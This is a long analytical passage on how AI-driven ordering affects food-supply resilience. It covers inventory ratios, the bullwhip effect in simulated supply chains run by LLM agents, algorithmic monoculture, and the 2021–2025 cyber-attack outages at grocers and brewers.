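A small effect could easily fail to show up in the ratio. If grocers with a tenth of the market cut their stock by 12%, as Amazon did in its first trial, the national ratio would move from 0.75 to 0.74, no more than it moved between June and July 2025. If grocers with half the market did so, it would drop to about 0.70, a visible change. The ratio also covers everything a food shop sells, so a grocer could carry less flour and more wine without changing it.

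Grocery wholesalers hold about as much. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Merchant Wholesalers, Except Manufacturers' Sales Branches and Offices* puts their stock at $57.8 billion in December 2025 and $56.9 billion in January 2026. Dividing by the Bureau's sales figures for those months gives 0.71 and 0.74 months of sales. The Bureau values stock at cost and sales at what customers paid, so the goods would last somewhat longer than these ratios suggest. Two winter months are too few to show a trend.

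The inventory-to-sales ratio can fall even when companies hold more stock. For American wholesalers of all goods, it fell from 1.30 to 1.19 in the year to April 2026. Modern Distribution Management's *U.S. Wholesale Sales Post More Strong Growth in April, Inventories Slow* (2026) reports that their stocks rose by 3.6% over that year, which implies that sales rose by about 13%. Those larger stocks would still cover fewer days of sales. A shock can also lower the ratio by itself. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Retailers* series, which covers all American retail, the ratio was between 1.09 and 1.13 from April to August 2021, when shops were struggling to restock after the first waves of the pandemic. By April 2026 it was back at 1.26.

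### The return to lean manufacturing

Several news outlets reported in August 2025 that American manufacturers were returning to lean inventories with the help of AI. The reports trace back to a single Reuters article, *Just in time?* (2025). Its main source is Kevin Carpenter, who runs the supply chain at the lawnmower maker Toro. Carpenter said Toro's inventories were probably back at their 2019 level. His team uses generative AI to suggest which parts to buy, when and from whom, and he listens to a daily AI-generated podcast based on the news.

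Reuters also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of supply-chain executives relying on larger stocks to absorb disruptions fell from 60% in 2022 to 34% in 2024. Data from the Institute for Supply Management, an American association of purchasing managers, show that manufacturers' stocks had mostly shrunk since expanding after the pandemic.

None of this shows that AI caused the fall. Manufacturers had built up unusually large stocks during the pandemic shortages and had reason to reduce them once deliveries recovered, because costs were rising and stock ties up money. Reuters reports that most companies were still only piloting generative AI. The fall also returned stocks to their 2019 levels, which managers had chosen before they had such tools.

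AI may still have affected how willing managers were to keep stocks low. Noha Tohamy, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told Reuters that companies without AI would react more slowly and be more likely to build up stock. If she is right, AI stops stocks rising in a crisis, and comparing stock levels before and after adoption would not reveal that effect. The interviews can't settle this, because Reuters spoke to no comparable manufacturer that didn't use AI.

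### Suppliers' stocks

A retailer can lower its own stock by ordering later and in smaller lots, which leaves the supplier to store the goods. Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com measured stock only in their own warehouses. If suppliers made goods to meet the 31% rise in Amazon's orders, they may have ended up storing some of the stock that Amazon no longer held.

The best evidence comes from outside the food industry. UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* describes a 2025 working paper by Shucheng Miao, Christopher Tang and three colleagues, who studied 239 listed American manufacturers and 796 of their suppliers. Few companies disclose how much AI they use, so the researchers counted job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Suppliers turned over their stock more efficiently when their customers advertised more of these jobs, even if the suppliers did not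 use AI themselves. The gains were larger after two years.

If the manufacturers had been pushing stock onto their suppliers, the suppliers' stock should have turned over more slowly. The researchers argue that better forecasts let manufacturers plan production more steadily, so suppliers get fewer last-minute orders. But companies that hire AI specialists may also be better run or growing faster, and job advertisements are an indirect measure of what software does.

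The result is better for suppliers' finances than for resilience. Tinned tomatoes moved from a supermarket's warehouse to the cannery's are still available if a port closes, but if both companies hold less stock because both can plan better, the country has fewer tomatoes in reserve.

### What happens in a major disruption

None of the retailers reported how its system performed in a major disruption. If such disruptions occur about every five years, a 26-week trial has roughly a one in ten chance of including one, and a 30-day trial has about a one in sixty chance. JD.com's higher availability in September is therefore evidence only of how its system handles ordinary late deliveries and busy weekends.

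Even a trial that ran through a disruption would be hard to interpret. Sales records don't show demand once a product has run out, and in a long disruption most of the demand would come after that point. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) points out that this unrecorded demand often determines which ordering method is better. Some customers buy a substitute, some wait and some give up, which is hard to model, so JD.com's researchers left lost sales out of their field results.

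Substitution would also make the groups harder to compare. If the brand of flour that the AI orders sold out first, customers would buy the other brand, and that would soon sell out too. A retailer could avoid this by comparing whole warehouses in different regions instead of individual products. Alibaba would have to set up such a comparison before the next disruption, because its network now orders everything Alibaba sells directly.

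## How automated ordering can amplify a disturbance

A supplier sees a retailer's orders but not its sales. Those orders can vary much more than customers' purchases do, and the swings tend to widen at each firm further from the shop. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can turn a minor disturbance into a shortage. A mill might run out of flour one week and have too much the next, even though people eat the same amount of bread in both weeks.

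Researchers study the effect with the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Each of four players runs one firm in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, players ship beer to the firm below and order more from the firm above. Deliveries take weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer knows what customers buy. In the usual version, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. That change alone sets off large swings in orders and stock.

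### One small rise in demand, through four firms

The flour shop from the earlier examples sells 1,000 bags a day. Suppose it buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a distributor, which buys from a mill. Each delivery takes four days, and each firm's software keeps four days' expected sales in stock or on order. Customers then start buying 1,040 bags a day.

If the software moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new figure, the shop's forecast rises by 8 bags. The shop has to replace the 40 extra bags it sold and needs 8 more for each of the four days, so it orders 72 extra. The wholesaler sees a rise of 72, does the same calculation and orders 130 extra. The distributor then orders 233 extra and the mill has to make 420 extra, so a 4% rise in sales becomes a 42% rise in milling.

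Every firm here followed its formula correctly and counted all the goods it had on order. The delivery delay causes the swing, because a firm that waits four days for flour has to order four days' worth of any increase at once. If deliveries took eight days, the mill would have to make 1,828 extra bags on the first day.

People can also amplify a disturbance by failing to allow for goods they have ordered but not yet received. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) ran the game with human players and estimated that the average player counted only about a third of these goods. He compares the mistake to a diner ordering another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

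To isolate the effect of undercounting goods on order, suppose that customers buy 40 extra bags on one day only, and that no firm changes its forecast. If every firm counts all its goods on order, each orders 40 extra bags once. If the shop counts only 34% of them, it orders 40 bags on the first day, counts 14 of those on the second day and orders another 26. By the time the first delivery arrives, the shop has ordered 95 bags to fill a gap of 40, and the mill has started to make 550.

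| Firm | Lasting rise, 4-day delivery: extra bags ordered on day one | Lasting rise, 8-day delivery: extra bags ordered on day one | One-day rise, a third of goods on order counted: extra bags ordered in four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 72 | 104 | 95 |
| Wholesaler | 130 | 270 | 191 |
| Distributor | 233 | 703 | 339 |
| Mill | 420 | 1,828 | 550 |

Once the deliveries arrive, every firm has too much flour and orders less than usual, which causes a second swing in orders up the chain. Sterman's players closed only about a quarter of any gap each week, so their swings built up more slowly than in this example.

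Knowing how customer demand will vary doesn't prevent the mistake. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) gave every player this information and removed the ordinary business reasons for uneven orders, such as price changes and rationing, but orders still swung.

Conventional ordering software counts goods already on order exactly, so it doesn't mistakenly order them again, but delays can still lead it to amplify a disturbance. An LLM agent works out each order afresh from a written description of its situation, so it could both overlook goods on order and amplify a disturbance because of delays.

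### Chains run by LLM agents

Researchers measure the swings by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so a hundredfold rise in variance means swings about ten times as wide.

How much AI agents amplify swings in demand depends heavily on their instructions. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, gave LLM agents access to supply-chain textbooks and had them play a 24-period game in which customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases. When the agents had to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out, the variance of orders at the factory was 109 times that of customer demand. When they had to put avoiding shortages first, it was 54,216 times, meaning that orders swung about 230 times as widely as demand. A grocer preparing for shocks might well tell its agent never to run out. If every firm in the chain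 did the same, their orders could cause the shortages they were trying to prevent.

Sharing information helped most of these chains. When each agent could see its supplier's stock, unfilled orders and delivery times, the factory's figure fell from 109 to 6 with balanced instructions and from 54,216 to 378 with cautious ones. But among agents told to keep stock low, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders varied more than they did without shared information.

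LLM agents and people differ more in their worst games than in their typical ones. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran each set-up 32 times with two DeepSeek and two GPT models, including GPT-5. The agents produced a bullwhip effect even though demand followed a known and steady pattern. The models' median order variances ranged from 12 to 23, compared with 20 and 31 in two groups of human players. The human groups' mean variances were 8,434 and 1,148, because a few people placed enormous orders. Sharing stock figures reduced the median variance for all four models and both human groups, though in one human group the reduction could have been due to chance.

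Whether AI outperforms people at the beer game can depend on whether it is compared with the average team or the median one. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared LLM agents with teams from classes of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, the total cost of storing beer and of owing it to customers averaged $3,207 for the student teams, $2,142 for agents running on GPT-5 mini and $728 for agents running on a small Qwen model. But the eleven teams' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini therefore did better than the student average but worse than the median team, while Qwen beat all but one team. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose costs came to $208,920, from these figures.

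### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues mainly studied whether an agent behaves the same way twice. They ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customers, rules and instructions every time. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. The Qwen model's costs averaged $1,585, and its worst run cost $2,847.

In repeated runs of a supply chain managed by LLM agents, the retailer's orders hardly varied between runs. The wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week. If an agent happens to order a few more cases in one run than in another, its stock is different the following week, so its next order is different too, and every firm above it reacts. The researchers call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so an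 LLM-run chain can create a disturbance without any outside change.

The researchers had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders varied as much as before. They concluded that random noise was not the cause. The model had no sound rule for ordering, so it consistently overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked goods already on the way.

A simple spending cap worked better. Each agent received a budget tied to twice the total customer demand and could not order beyond it. This cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. In the 20-week game, it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. But the researchers based the cap on total demand, which a grocer would not know in advance. A cap that suits normal trade could keep a grocer from ordering enough during a real surge, such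 as the one in March 2020, when British millers doubled their output of small bags of flour.

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week sales history with an analysis of its ups and downs helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's sales alone.

The swings shrank most when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train one shared Qwen model on the results of all four firms. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the worst run cost $1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. Separate training is closer to what supermarkets, wholesalers and millers would do, because they are separate companies that would each train software on their own costs.

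### Four models and a typhoon warning

Unlike an ordinary ordering formula, an LLM agent can read a written warning, which ought to help in a rare shock. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested this in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, using a chain of retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. They based the port's closure and recovery on records of 240 typhoons and 136 ports.

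On day 11 of a 40-day game, all four firms learn that the port has a 50% chance of closing. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. On day 16 the port authority decides whether to close the port for three days from day 17. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock only on days 11 and 12. The researchers weighted each outcome by its probability and compared the chain's average cost with and without the warnings.

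The simulation first ran an ordering formula through 1,000 versions of customer demand. A three-day closure keeps 12 units from the importer, so a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6 units. The best response was for only the importer to hold extra stock, about 3 units. This saved 6.3 in costs, while the typhoon threat added 57.7 on average, so even a well-used warning recovered only about a ninth of the loss. When all four firms added stock equal to the full expected shortage, costs rose by 62.8, more than the typhoon threat itself had added. The retailer and wholesaler had pulled stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it.

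Joo and his colleagues then had LLM agents run all four firms, using one model per chain and ten versions of demand. The table compares the agents' orders with those of an importer that buffers the full expected shortage, in the case where the update is that the storm is coming.

| Model | Extra orders, as a multiple of the formula's | Share of goods on order that agents counted | Rise in average cost caused by the warnings |
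|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 69–90% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 47–80% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 52–84% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 27% or less | 169 |

The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains. The increase could be due to chance for the two GPT chains, but the two Claude chains did worse with warnings in all ten versions of demand. Even when the port closed, no chain benefited on average from a warning. Between 44% and 90% of the losses came from false alarms, after which firms had to store goods they didn't need.

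Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus during the warning but lost far more. Its agents placed most of their extra orders too late for the goods to get through the port before it shut, and ordered still more during the closure. Its wholesaler used up the importer's stock, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled. The retailer, wholesaler, importer and factory in that chain all stocked up, though the port supplied only the importer. Governments do much the same when they all buy grain at once.

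In normal weather, none of the four models amplified demand at any firm, while a rule imitating Sterman's human players produced order variance at the factory 3.8 times that of customers. These models are newer than those in the earlier experiments, and their results show that using LLM agents does not inevitably cause the bullwhip effect.

The Claude chains also held more stock in ordinary times, which absorbed the shock of a closure without warning. The closure added only 14 or 15 to their costs, compared with 55 for the lean formula. But the extra stock was expensive. In ordinary times, the Opus chain cost 44% more than the formula, and the Sonnet chain 77% more.

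Joo and colleagues used one wording of the instructions and set the models to reason only briefly. They tested ten versions of demand, which is enough to show a large loss but not a small gain, so the evidence against the Claude chains is much stronger than that against the GPT chains.

### A fire at the supplier

Earlier models were not this steady in Jiang's and Long's experiments, and some small recent ones aren't either. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) adapted a classroom factory game into a chain of four companies and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna run it for 12 periods. In half the games a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. Each model made 288 decisions over six games, which used three versions of customer demand.

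With the LLM agents, the retailer's order variance was 7 to 25 times that of customers, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. With a textbook formula that topped up stock to a target, the multiples were 6 for the retailer and 41 for the supplier, or 7 and 120 with the fire. The simplest rule, in which each company ordered exactly what its own customer had ordered, did best. Customers still got everything they wanted, and variance stayed at or below that of customers, except at the supplier during the fire, where it rose to 6.6 times.

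Much of the agents' amplification came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39–60% of their decisions, then placed several large orders in a row, although the game had no fixed cost per order. They reported that stock and incoming goods would cover demand, which suggests they counted goods in transit but reacted in bursts. The agents rarely tried to break the rules on cash and truck space, and none proposed a secret payment to another company.

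In the first round of games, some calls to the models failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. These errors affected 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions and 8 of Luna's, making both models look more erratic than they were. A real ordering system also needs to distinguish a decision to order nothing from a failed call.

Amar then repeated the games. In the games with a fire, Luna had no failed calls in either round, so only the model's own randomness could explain any difference between the rounds. In one of these games, the factory's variance ratio rose from 6.9 in the first round to 113.4 in the second. In another, the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2. Judging by the second round alone, the fire multiplied the factory's variance ratio by about six, but judging by the first, it made almost no difference. Three games are far too few to show how a model responds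 to a shock, and a company could easily approve a bad agent after testing it on a handful of simulated crises.

### When many firms share a model

The simulations put one firm at each step. In a real food system, many shops order from the same mill, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose ten shops' forecasts are each typically off by 200 bags of flour a day. If the errors are unrelated, the combined orders are off by about 630 bags, which is 200 times the square root of ten.

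Now suppose that all ten buy the same AI forecast, which is typically out by only 140 bags but is wrong in the same direction everywhere. Their combined orders are then out by 1,400. Each shop has a better forecast than before, but the mill faces an error more than twice as large. A correlation of more than about 0.12 between the shops' errors is enough to wipe out the mill's gain from the better forecasts. The example overstates the change, though, because a heatwave or a bank holiday already makes many shops' forecasts wrong in the same direction.

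Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the crop across a region planted with a single variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate.

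If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had ranked the candidates itself, it might have spotted a better one whom the algorithm had ranked too low. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgement. The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since two firms that both had the correct ranking would hire the best two people.

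Grocers choosing suppliers face a similar problem. If two of them score mills with the same software, both will favour the same mill, and a good mill that the software underrates may get no orders from either. It might then close, leaving both grocers with one fewer alternative supplier. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof does not cover orders for flour, where the harm comes from errors adding up.

Later theorists think the hiring problem is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the shared tool. In its simulations, a tool that averaged many independent estimates avoided much of the harm because it kept information that a single shared estimate loses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

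No published study appears to show algorithmic monoculture in food, meaning grocers or traders cutting or raising orders together because they used the same model, data or software supplier. Some of the conditions for it exist. One company's software forecasts sales for 600 Delhaize stores, and one neural network orders everything that Alibaba sells directly on Tmall. But researchers would need competing grocers' daily orders to detect a shared error, and grocers don't publish those.

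The simulations suggest mixed effects when firms share a model. In the typhoon study, firms running on the same model did stock up together, but the Terra chain's retailer and wholesaler barely did. When Jiang and colleagues put one stronger model at the wholesaler, distributor or factory in a chain of weaker ones, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's rose. The chain performed best when all four firms used the stronger model. Luna's repeated games showed that identical LLMs do not always place identical orders. A conventional network gives the same answer to the same data every time, so it carries more risk of a shared error.

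### How closely real companies resemble the game

HLPE-FSN found that LLM agents rarely run real food supply chains. Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com instead use neural networks built for the task. Amazon's network takes into account orders already on their way, so it is much less likely to order too much by overlooking them.

Delays could still cause these networks to amplify changes in demand, because they are trained to increase their owner's profit without counting what uneven orders cost a supplier. A supplier that mistook the 31% rise in Amazon's orders for an equal rise in consumer demand would have made far too much, though Andaz and colleagues measured only total orders, not how much they fluctuated.

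The beer game leaves out most of what a manager could do to limit amplification. It has one product and one supplier for each firm, and the players cannot talk to each other. In practice, a miller who receives a triple order can call the customer to ask why, and a buyer can switch suppliers. Long and colleagues cite field research in which the size of the bullwhip effect varied between industries. Suppliers of American manufacturers that advertised more AI jobs also turned over their stock faster, which is some evidence against amplification, since wider swings in orders should have left those suppliers with more idle stock.

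Comparisons with people need the same caution, because most of the human players were students and LLMs are a poor substitute for human subjects. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine published experiments with LLMs in place of people. The models usually reproduced the average effect but not the spread of human decisions, including the extremes. An LLM-run game therefore can't show how often a panicking manager would badly disrupt a supply chain, or how often an AI agent would do better.

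The experiments show that large swings among suppliers need not reach customers. In Amar's games, the agents met at least 94% of customer demand every time, even after the fire. Every company started with two periods' worth of stock, which covered the gaps in supply. A British supermarket with little or no stock on site would have empty shelves soon after the first missed delivery.

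## What happens when the ordering and delivery software stops

When ordering or delivery software stops, a supermarket can miss a delivery even if the food is in the warehouse and a lorry and driver are ready. Since 2021, cyber-attacks have stopped this software at a meat packer, a brewer, a wholesaler and two British grocers. The attacks did not damage buildings, vehicles or food, though some of the food later spoiled. The amount that still reached customers depended largely on how much of the software's work people could do by hand.

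### One pallet from order to shelf

To restock a shop with flour for the weekend, the retailer's software forecasts the shop's sales, subtracts the flour it already has and sends an electronic order to the mill. If the software stops, the mill may have plenty of flour but won't know which shops need it. Missing orders can also close a factory whose machines all work. A cyber-attack on the Japanese brewer Asahi in September 2025 did not directly affect its production systems, according to Drinks Intel, but many breweries closed for a time because the company couldn't process or ship orders.

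The mill's software schedules milling and prints a label with the batch and date. In the warehouse, another program records which bay holds each pallet and directs a worker to it. Without that record, staff have to search the aisles with a printed list that goes out of date as soon as someone moves a pallet. A specialist quoted in FoodNavigator's *The Big One* (2026) expects the loss of planning, labelling or warehouse systems to close sites "even when physical assets remain intact".

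Before a lorry leaves, somebody has to confirm, often electronically, that the pallet matches the order and is fit for sale. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that food without this digital confirmation is unusable in practice, because nobody can release, insure or legally sell it. He imagines drivers waiting in loaded lorries while their release codes fail. The companies that had outages mostly describe slow picking and lost orders instead, so their staff seem to have found other ways to release goods.

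When the flour arrives, the shop scans it into its stock record, and the retailer's software matches the delivery to the mill's invoice. If staff shelve the flour without scanning it, the next automatic order will be too large, even if the software is working again by then. A company therefore has a backlog to clear after its software restarts. The American wholesaler United Natural Foods (UNFI) was still catching up on purchase orders, invoices and payments three weeks after its core systems came back, according to its *Special Call* (2025), a briefing for investors.

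### Five outages

In the four attacks of 2025, the companies themselves switched off much of the software to stop the damage from spreading. Asahi isolated its data centre four hours after the trouble began. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), defended this approach in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), but warned that rebuilding the systems safely takes months. Most of the disruption at the Co-op, another British grocer, began on 2 May, when the company blocked traffic in part of its network, a week after the intruders got in.

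Most of the figures in the table come from the companies' own publications, including M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025) and Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026). Livestock specialist James Mitchell compiled the cattle figures in *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update*.

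| Company | Software down | Effect on supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, meat packer (United States) | About three days in June 2021 | US cattle slaughter down 22% on the Tuesday and 13% on the Wednesday | Less than a day's production |
| M&S, food and clothing retailer | From April 2025, restored in stages until autumn | Gaps on food shelves, but food sales up 7.8% over the half-year | Food profit margin down from 5.1% to 2.0% |
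| Co-op, grocer | About two weeks in May 2025 | Widespread shortages; £206m of lost sales | £80m by early July |
| UNFI, wholesaler | From 6 June 2025; ordering back after 10 days, core systems after 20 | $350–400m of lost sales | $65–75m |
| Asahi, brewer | From 29 September 2025; electronic ordering back after nine weeks | October–December revenue at about 70–90% of the previous year's | Nearly ¥40bn |

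JBS had about a fifth of American cattle capacity, so the 22% fall suggests that nearly all its plants stopped and that other packers made up almost none of the loss. The US Department of Agriculture asked those packers to produce more, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. By Thursday slaughter was back to normal, and on Saturday it was 26% higher than two weeks before, probably because plants ran extra shifts. JBS expected to recover its lost output by the end of the following week, according to Just Food. Unlike a salad packer, JBS could catch up because its plants had spare hours and cattle can wait a few days.

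UNFI lost sales worth between four and five days of normal trade. If nearly all of the loss fell in the 20 days before its core systems returned, the company still sold almost four-fifths of what it usually would in that time. Warehouse staff picked orders more slowly and worked overtime. The slower work, overtime and spoiled food cost about $20 million, while the lost sales reduced earnings by $40–50 million.

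M&S protected its food sales by accepting more waste. Staff forecast, ordered and allocated food by hand, and sent shops more than they could sell at full price. This follows the newsvendor rule for cases where forecasts get worse and empty shelves are expensive. RTÉ reported that some shelves still had gaps. The fall in profit margin on about £4.5 billion of food sales was worth roughly £140 million. M&S attributes most of it to price cuts, waste and stock losses under manual allocation, though new taxes on packaging and employment also raised its costs. The £140 million is therefore a rough, probably high, estimate of how much the software saves in a normal half-year.

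Waste fell once the systems were working again. According to M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), food profit for the whole year was only 9.6% lower, at £444.5 million.

Asahi began taking orders by hand on 1 October, in person, by telephone and by fax. An Asahi spokesperson said in November that shipments were at 10% of normal, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but the revenue figures suggest that far more got through. The company coped partly by selling a smaller range of products. Its breweries at first made only Super Dry, its main beer. Convenience stores still sold Super Dry, but soft drinks ran short. One Tokyo bar that relied on another Asahi beer ran out within a week. Asahi did not resume shipping all its products until April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi Group’s Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* (2026).

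### Doing the software's work by hand

Paper procedures, staff who can place orders by hand and managers with the authority to override a system are a form of slack. Alzuhair claims that manual intervention becomes necessary after about 72 hours. He cites only "previous incidents", without data, and calls his scenario a stress test rather than a prediction. The five outages don't support 72 hours as a threshold. UNFI and the Co-op turned to workarounds within hours and Asahi within two days, and JBS's plants were nearly back to normal after three days.

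For a shop with little stock, 72 hours would be far too late. The flour shop in the earlier examples has 1,158 bags on average and sells 1,000 a day, so it would run out after about 28 hours. With the AI forecast and its smaller safety stock, it would run out after 23 hours. Staff need to be able to order by hand on the first day and keep doing it for weeks.

Alzuhair's argument about skills is stronger. He writes that companies see manual procedures as a cost and gradually abandon them, so staff never learn to do a job that the software always does. Norman told MPs that M&S shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years. They managed, and Norman remembers working with clipboards, but M&S will lose this knowledge as older employees retire unless it trains younger ones. None of the companies published figures on how fast people worked by hand, so nobody can tell from these outages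 how much skill has already been lost.

The Co-op had paper procedures for its depots, but Dominic Kendal-Ward, its general counsel, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that what matters is how often a company tests them. He thought the most useful preparation had been agreeing how to make decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which system will fail. Managers sent scarce food first to "lifeline" stores in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers can't easily go to another shop.

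M&S and the Co-op drew different lessons. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's technology, said relying on paper was unsustainable and wanted a second, separate digital system for essential work. Paper is cheap, but the Co-op had widespread shortages while it relied on manual processes, according to the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025). A second system would be faster and much more expensive. Norman said that banks probably pay for three times the computing capacity they need, and that a retailer can't afford to do the same.

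A simple ordering rule would help with either approach. The rule that did best in Amar's games, ordering whatever the customer has just ordered, takes only pencil and paper. The Co-op's tills were on a separate part of its network and kept working, so its shops would still have had the sales figures they needed to follow it.

### What AI adds to the risk

None of the five companies blamed AI for its outage. The outages mostly stopped ordinary software for orders, stock records and warehouses, and a company without AI would have had much the same trouble. M&S wrote in May 2026 that it was using AI "selectively", in areas such as pricing, reducing waste and personalised offers. The outages are therefore evidence about digitization, and an argument that AI makes food systems more fragile needs evidence of what AI changes beyond that.

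One such change is that a company with better forecasts has less stock on hand when it loses them. Suppose the flour shop's software stops, and staff working from memory are typically wrong by 300 bags a day. The shop would run out in 14% of order cycles with its old safety stock of 658 bags, but in 22% with the 461 bags it keeps when it uses an AI forecast. Staff could avoid this by ordering more, as M&S's staff did, but they would then waste more of any food that spoils.

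AI can also fail without stopping. In Amar's games, failed calls to the models became orders of zero. Staff notice a blank screen at once, but they may think an order of zero is deliberate until the shelf is empty. People who no longer place orders themselves are less likely to recognise a bad one.

Mario Daigle and Odd, in *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI makes criminals' cyberattacks faster and cheaper, so that even small farms become worthwhile targets. They describe a 2025 case in Canada in which someone remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a grain-drying silo, though they don't attribute it to AI. If they are right about AI, outages will become more frequent even for companies that don't use it.

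Automated systems can also shorten an outage. The Co-op's software detected the intruders within minutes and restricted the account they were using. The company kept the attackers from locking its data and restored service about two weeks after the main disruption began. M&S noticed its intruders two days after they got in and took months to recover. UNFI's chief executive, Sandy Douglas, said that once electronic ordering returned, customers who used it recovered a little sooner than the others.

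Old software seems to have caused some of the longest delays. Norman said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems made it harder to seal off one part from another. Tetsutaro Uehara, a professor of information technology, told reporters that the mix of systems Asahi had inherited through acquisitions had hindered its recovery. Both explanations suggest that companies should modernise their software rather than use less of it. The explanations are plausible, but they cover only two cases, and M&S had finished installing a new food forecasting and ordering system in the financial year before the attack.

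### When grocers share a software supplier

Rival brewers supplied much of the beer that replaced Asahi's. Sapporo increased production, while Kirin limited shipments of some products to keep supplying its main ones. They could do this because their own software was working. If rival companies rely on the same software supplier, one failure can stop all of them and leave their customers without alternatives.

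Ordering and delivery software has already failed on a small scale. In late 2024, a cyber-attack hit Blue Yonder, whose cloud software Morrisons and other large retailers use. Most of Morrisons' British warehouses went back to manual processes, and the attack also affected Starbucks stores in the United States, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2025). The Center says this proves that a single attack can bring global operations to a standstill. That goes too far, since the warehouses could still work by hand. But neither company was the target, and a grocer comparing mills or hauliers may not know which of them use the same software.

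Shared depots can spread a failure in the same way. Britain's independent co-operative societies buy food through the Co-op, and their shops ran short although nobody had attacked them. The Co-op's separate wholesale network kept working because it did not depend on the systems that the Co-op had shut down. Managers used it to send about 350,000 cases to 209 of these shops, or around 1,700 per shop, according to Co-op's *Results for six months ended 05 July 2025* (2025).

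*When Food Systems Fracture* (Hatton, 2026), a post on the blog of the journal publisher MDPI, describes a study in which researchers consulted 31 experts. It names cyber-attacks, extreme weather and international conflict as possible triggers of an acute food crisis in Britain, but does not say how likely such a crisis is. A crisis of that kind would be far worse than anything the attacks so far have caused. M&S and the Co-op were attacked within about a week of each other, but customers could still shop at other supermarkets. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, worried about several retailers failing together while false rumours of shortages spread online. Norman told him he knew of no forum where government and companies rehearsed for that.

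## How efficiency concentrates trade routes and processing plants

Rival grocers often share a mill, a port or a slaughterhouse because it is cheaper, just as they share a software supplier. Suppose a shop buys 1,000 bags of flour a day and can get them for 60p each from one mill or 61p from another. A program that minimizes cost will order every bag from the cheaper mill, even if the gap is only a hundredth of a penny. Ordering a tenth of the flour from the other mill would cost only £1 a day more, and the shop would then have an open account with a second supplier if the first one closed. But the program doesn't count that benefit unless someone assigns it a value.

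Minimizing delivery costs also reduces the number of routes in use. If a retailer supplies 100 shops from five mills, there are 500 possible routes. Linear programming, the standard method for finding the cheapest delivery plan, can always find a cheapest plan that uses at most 104 routes, one fewer than the number of mills and shops combined. Every shop needs at least one route, so under that plan at least 96 of the 100 shops each get their supply from only one mill.

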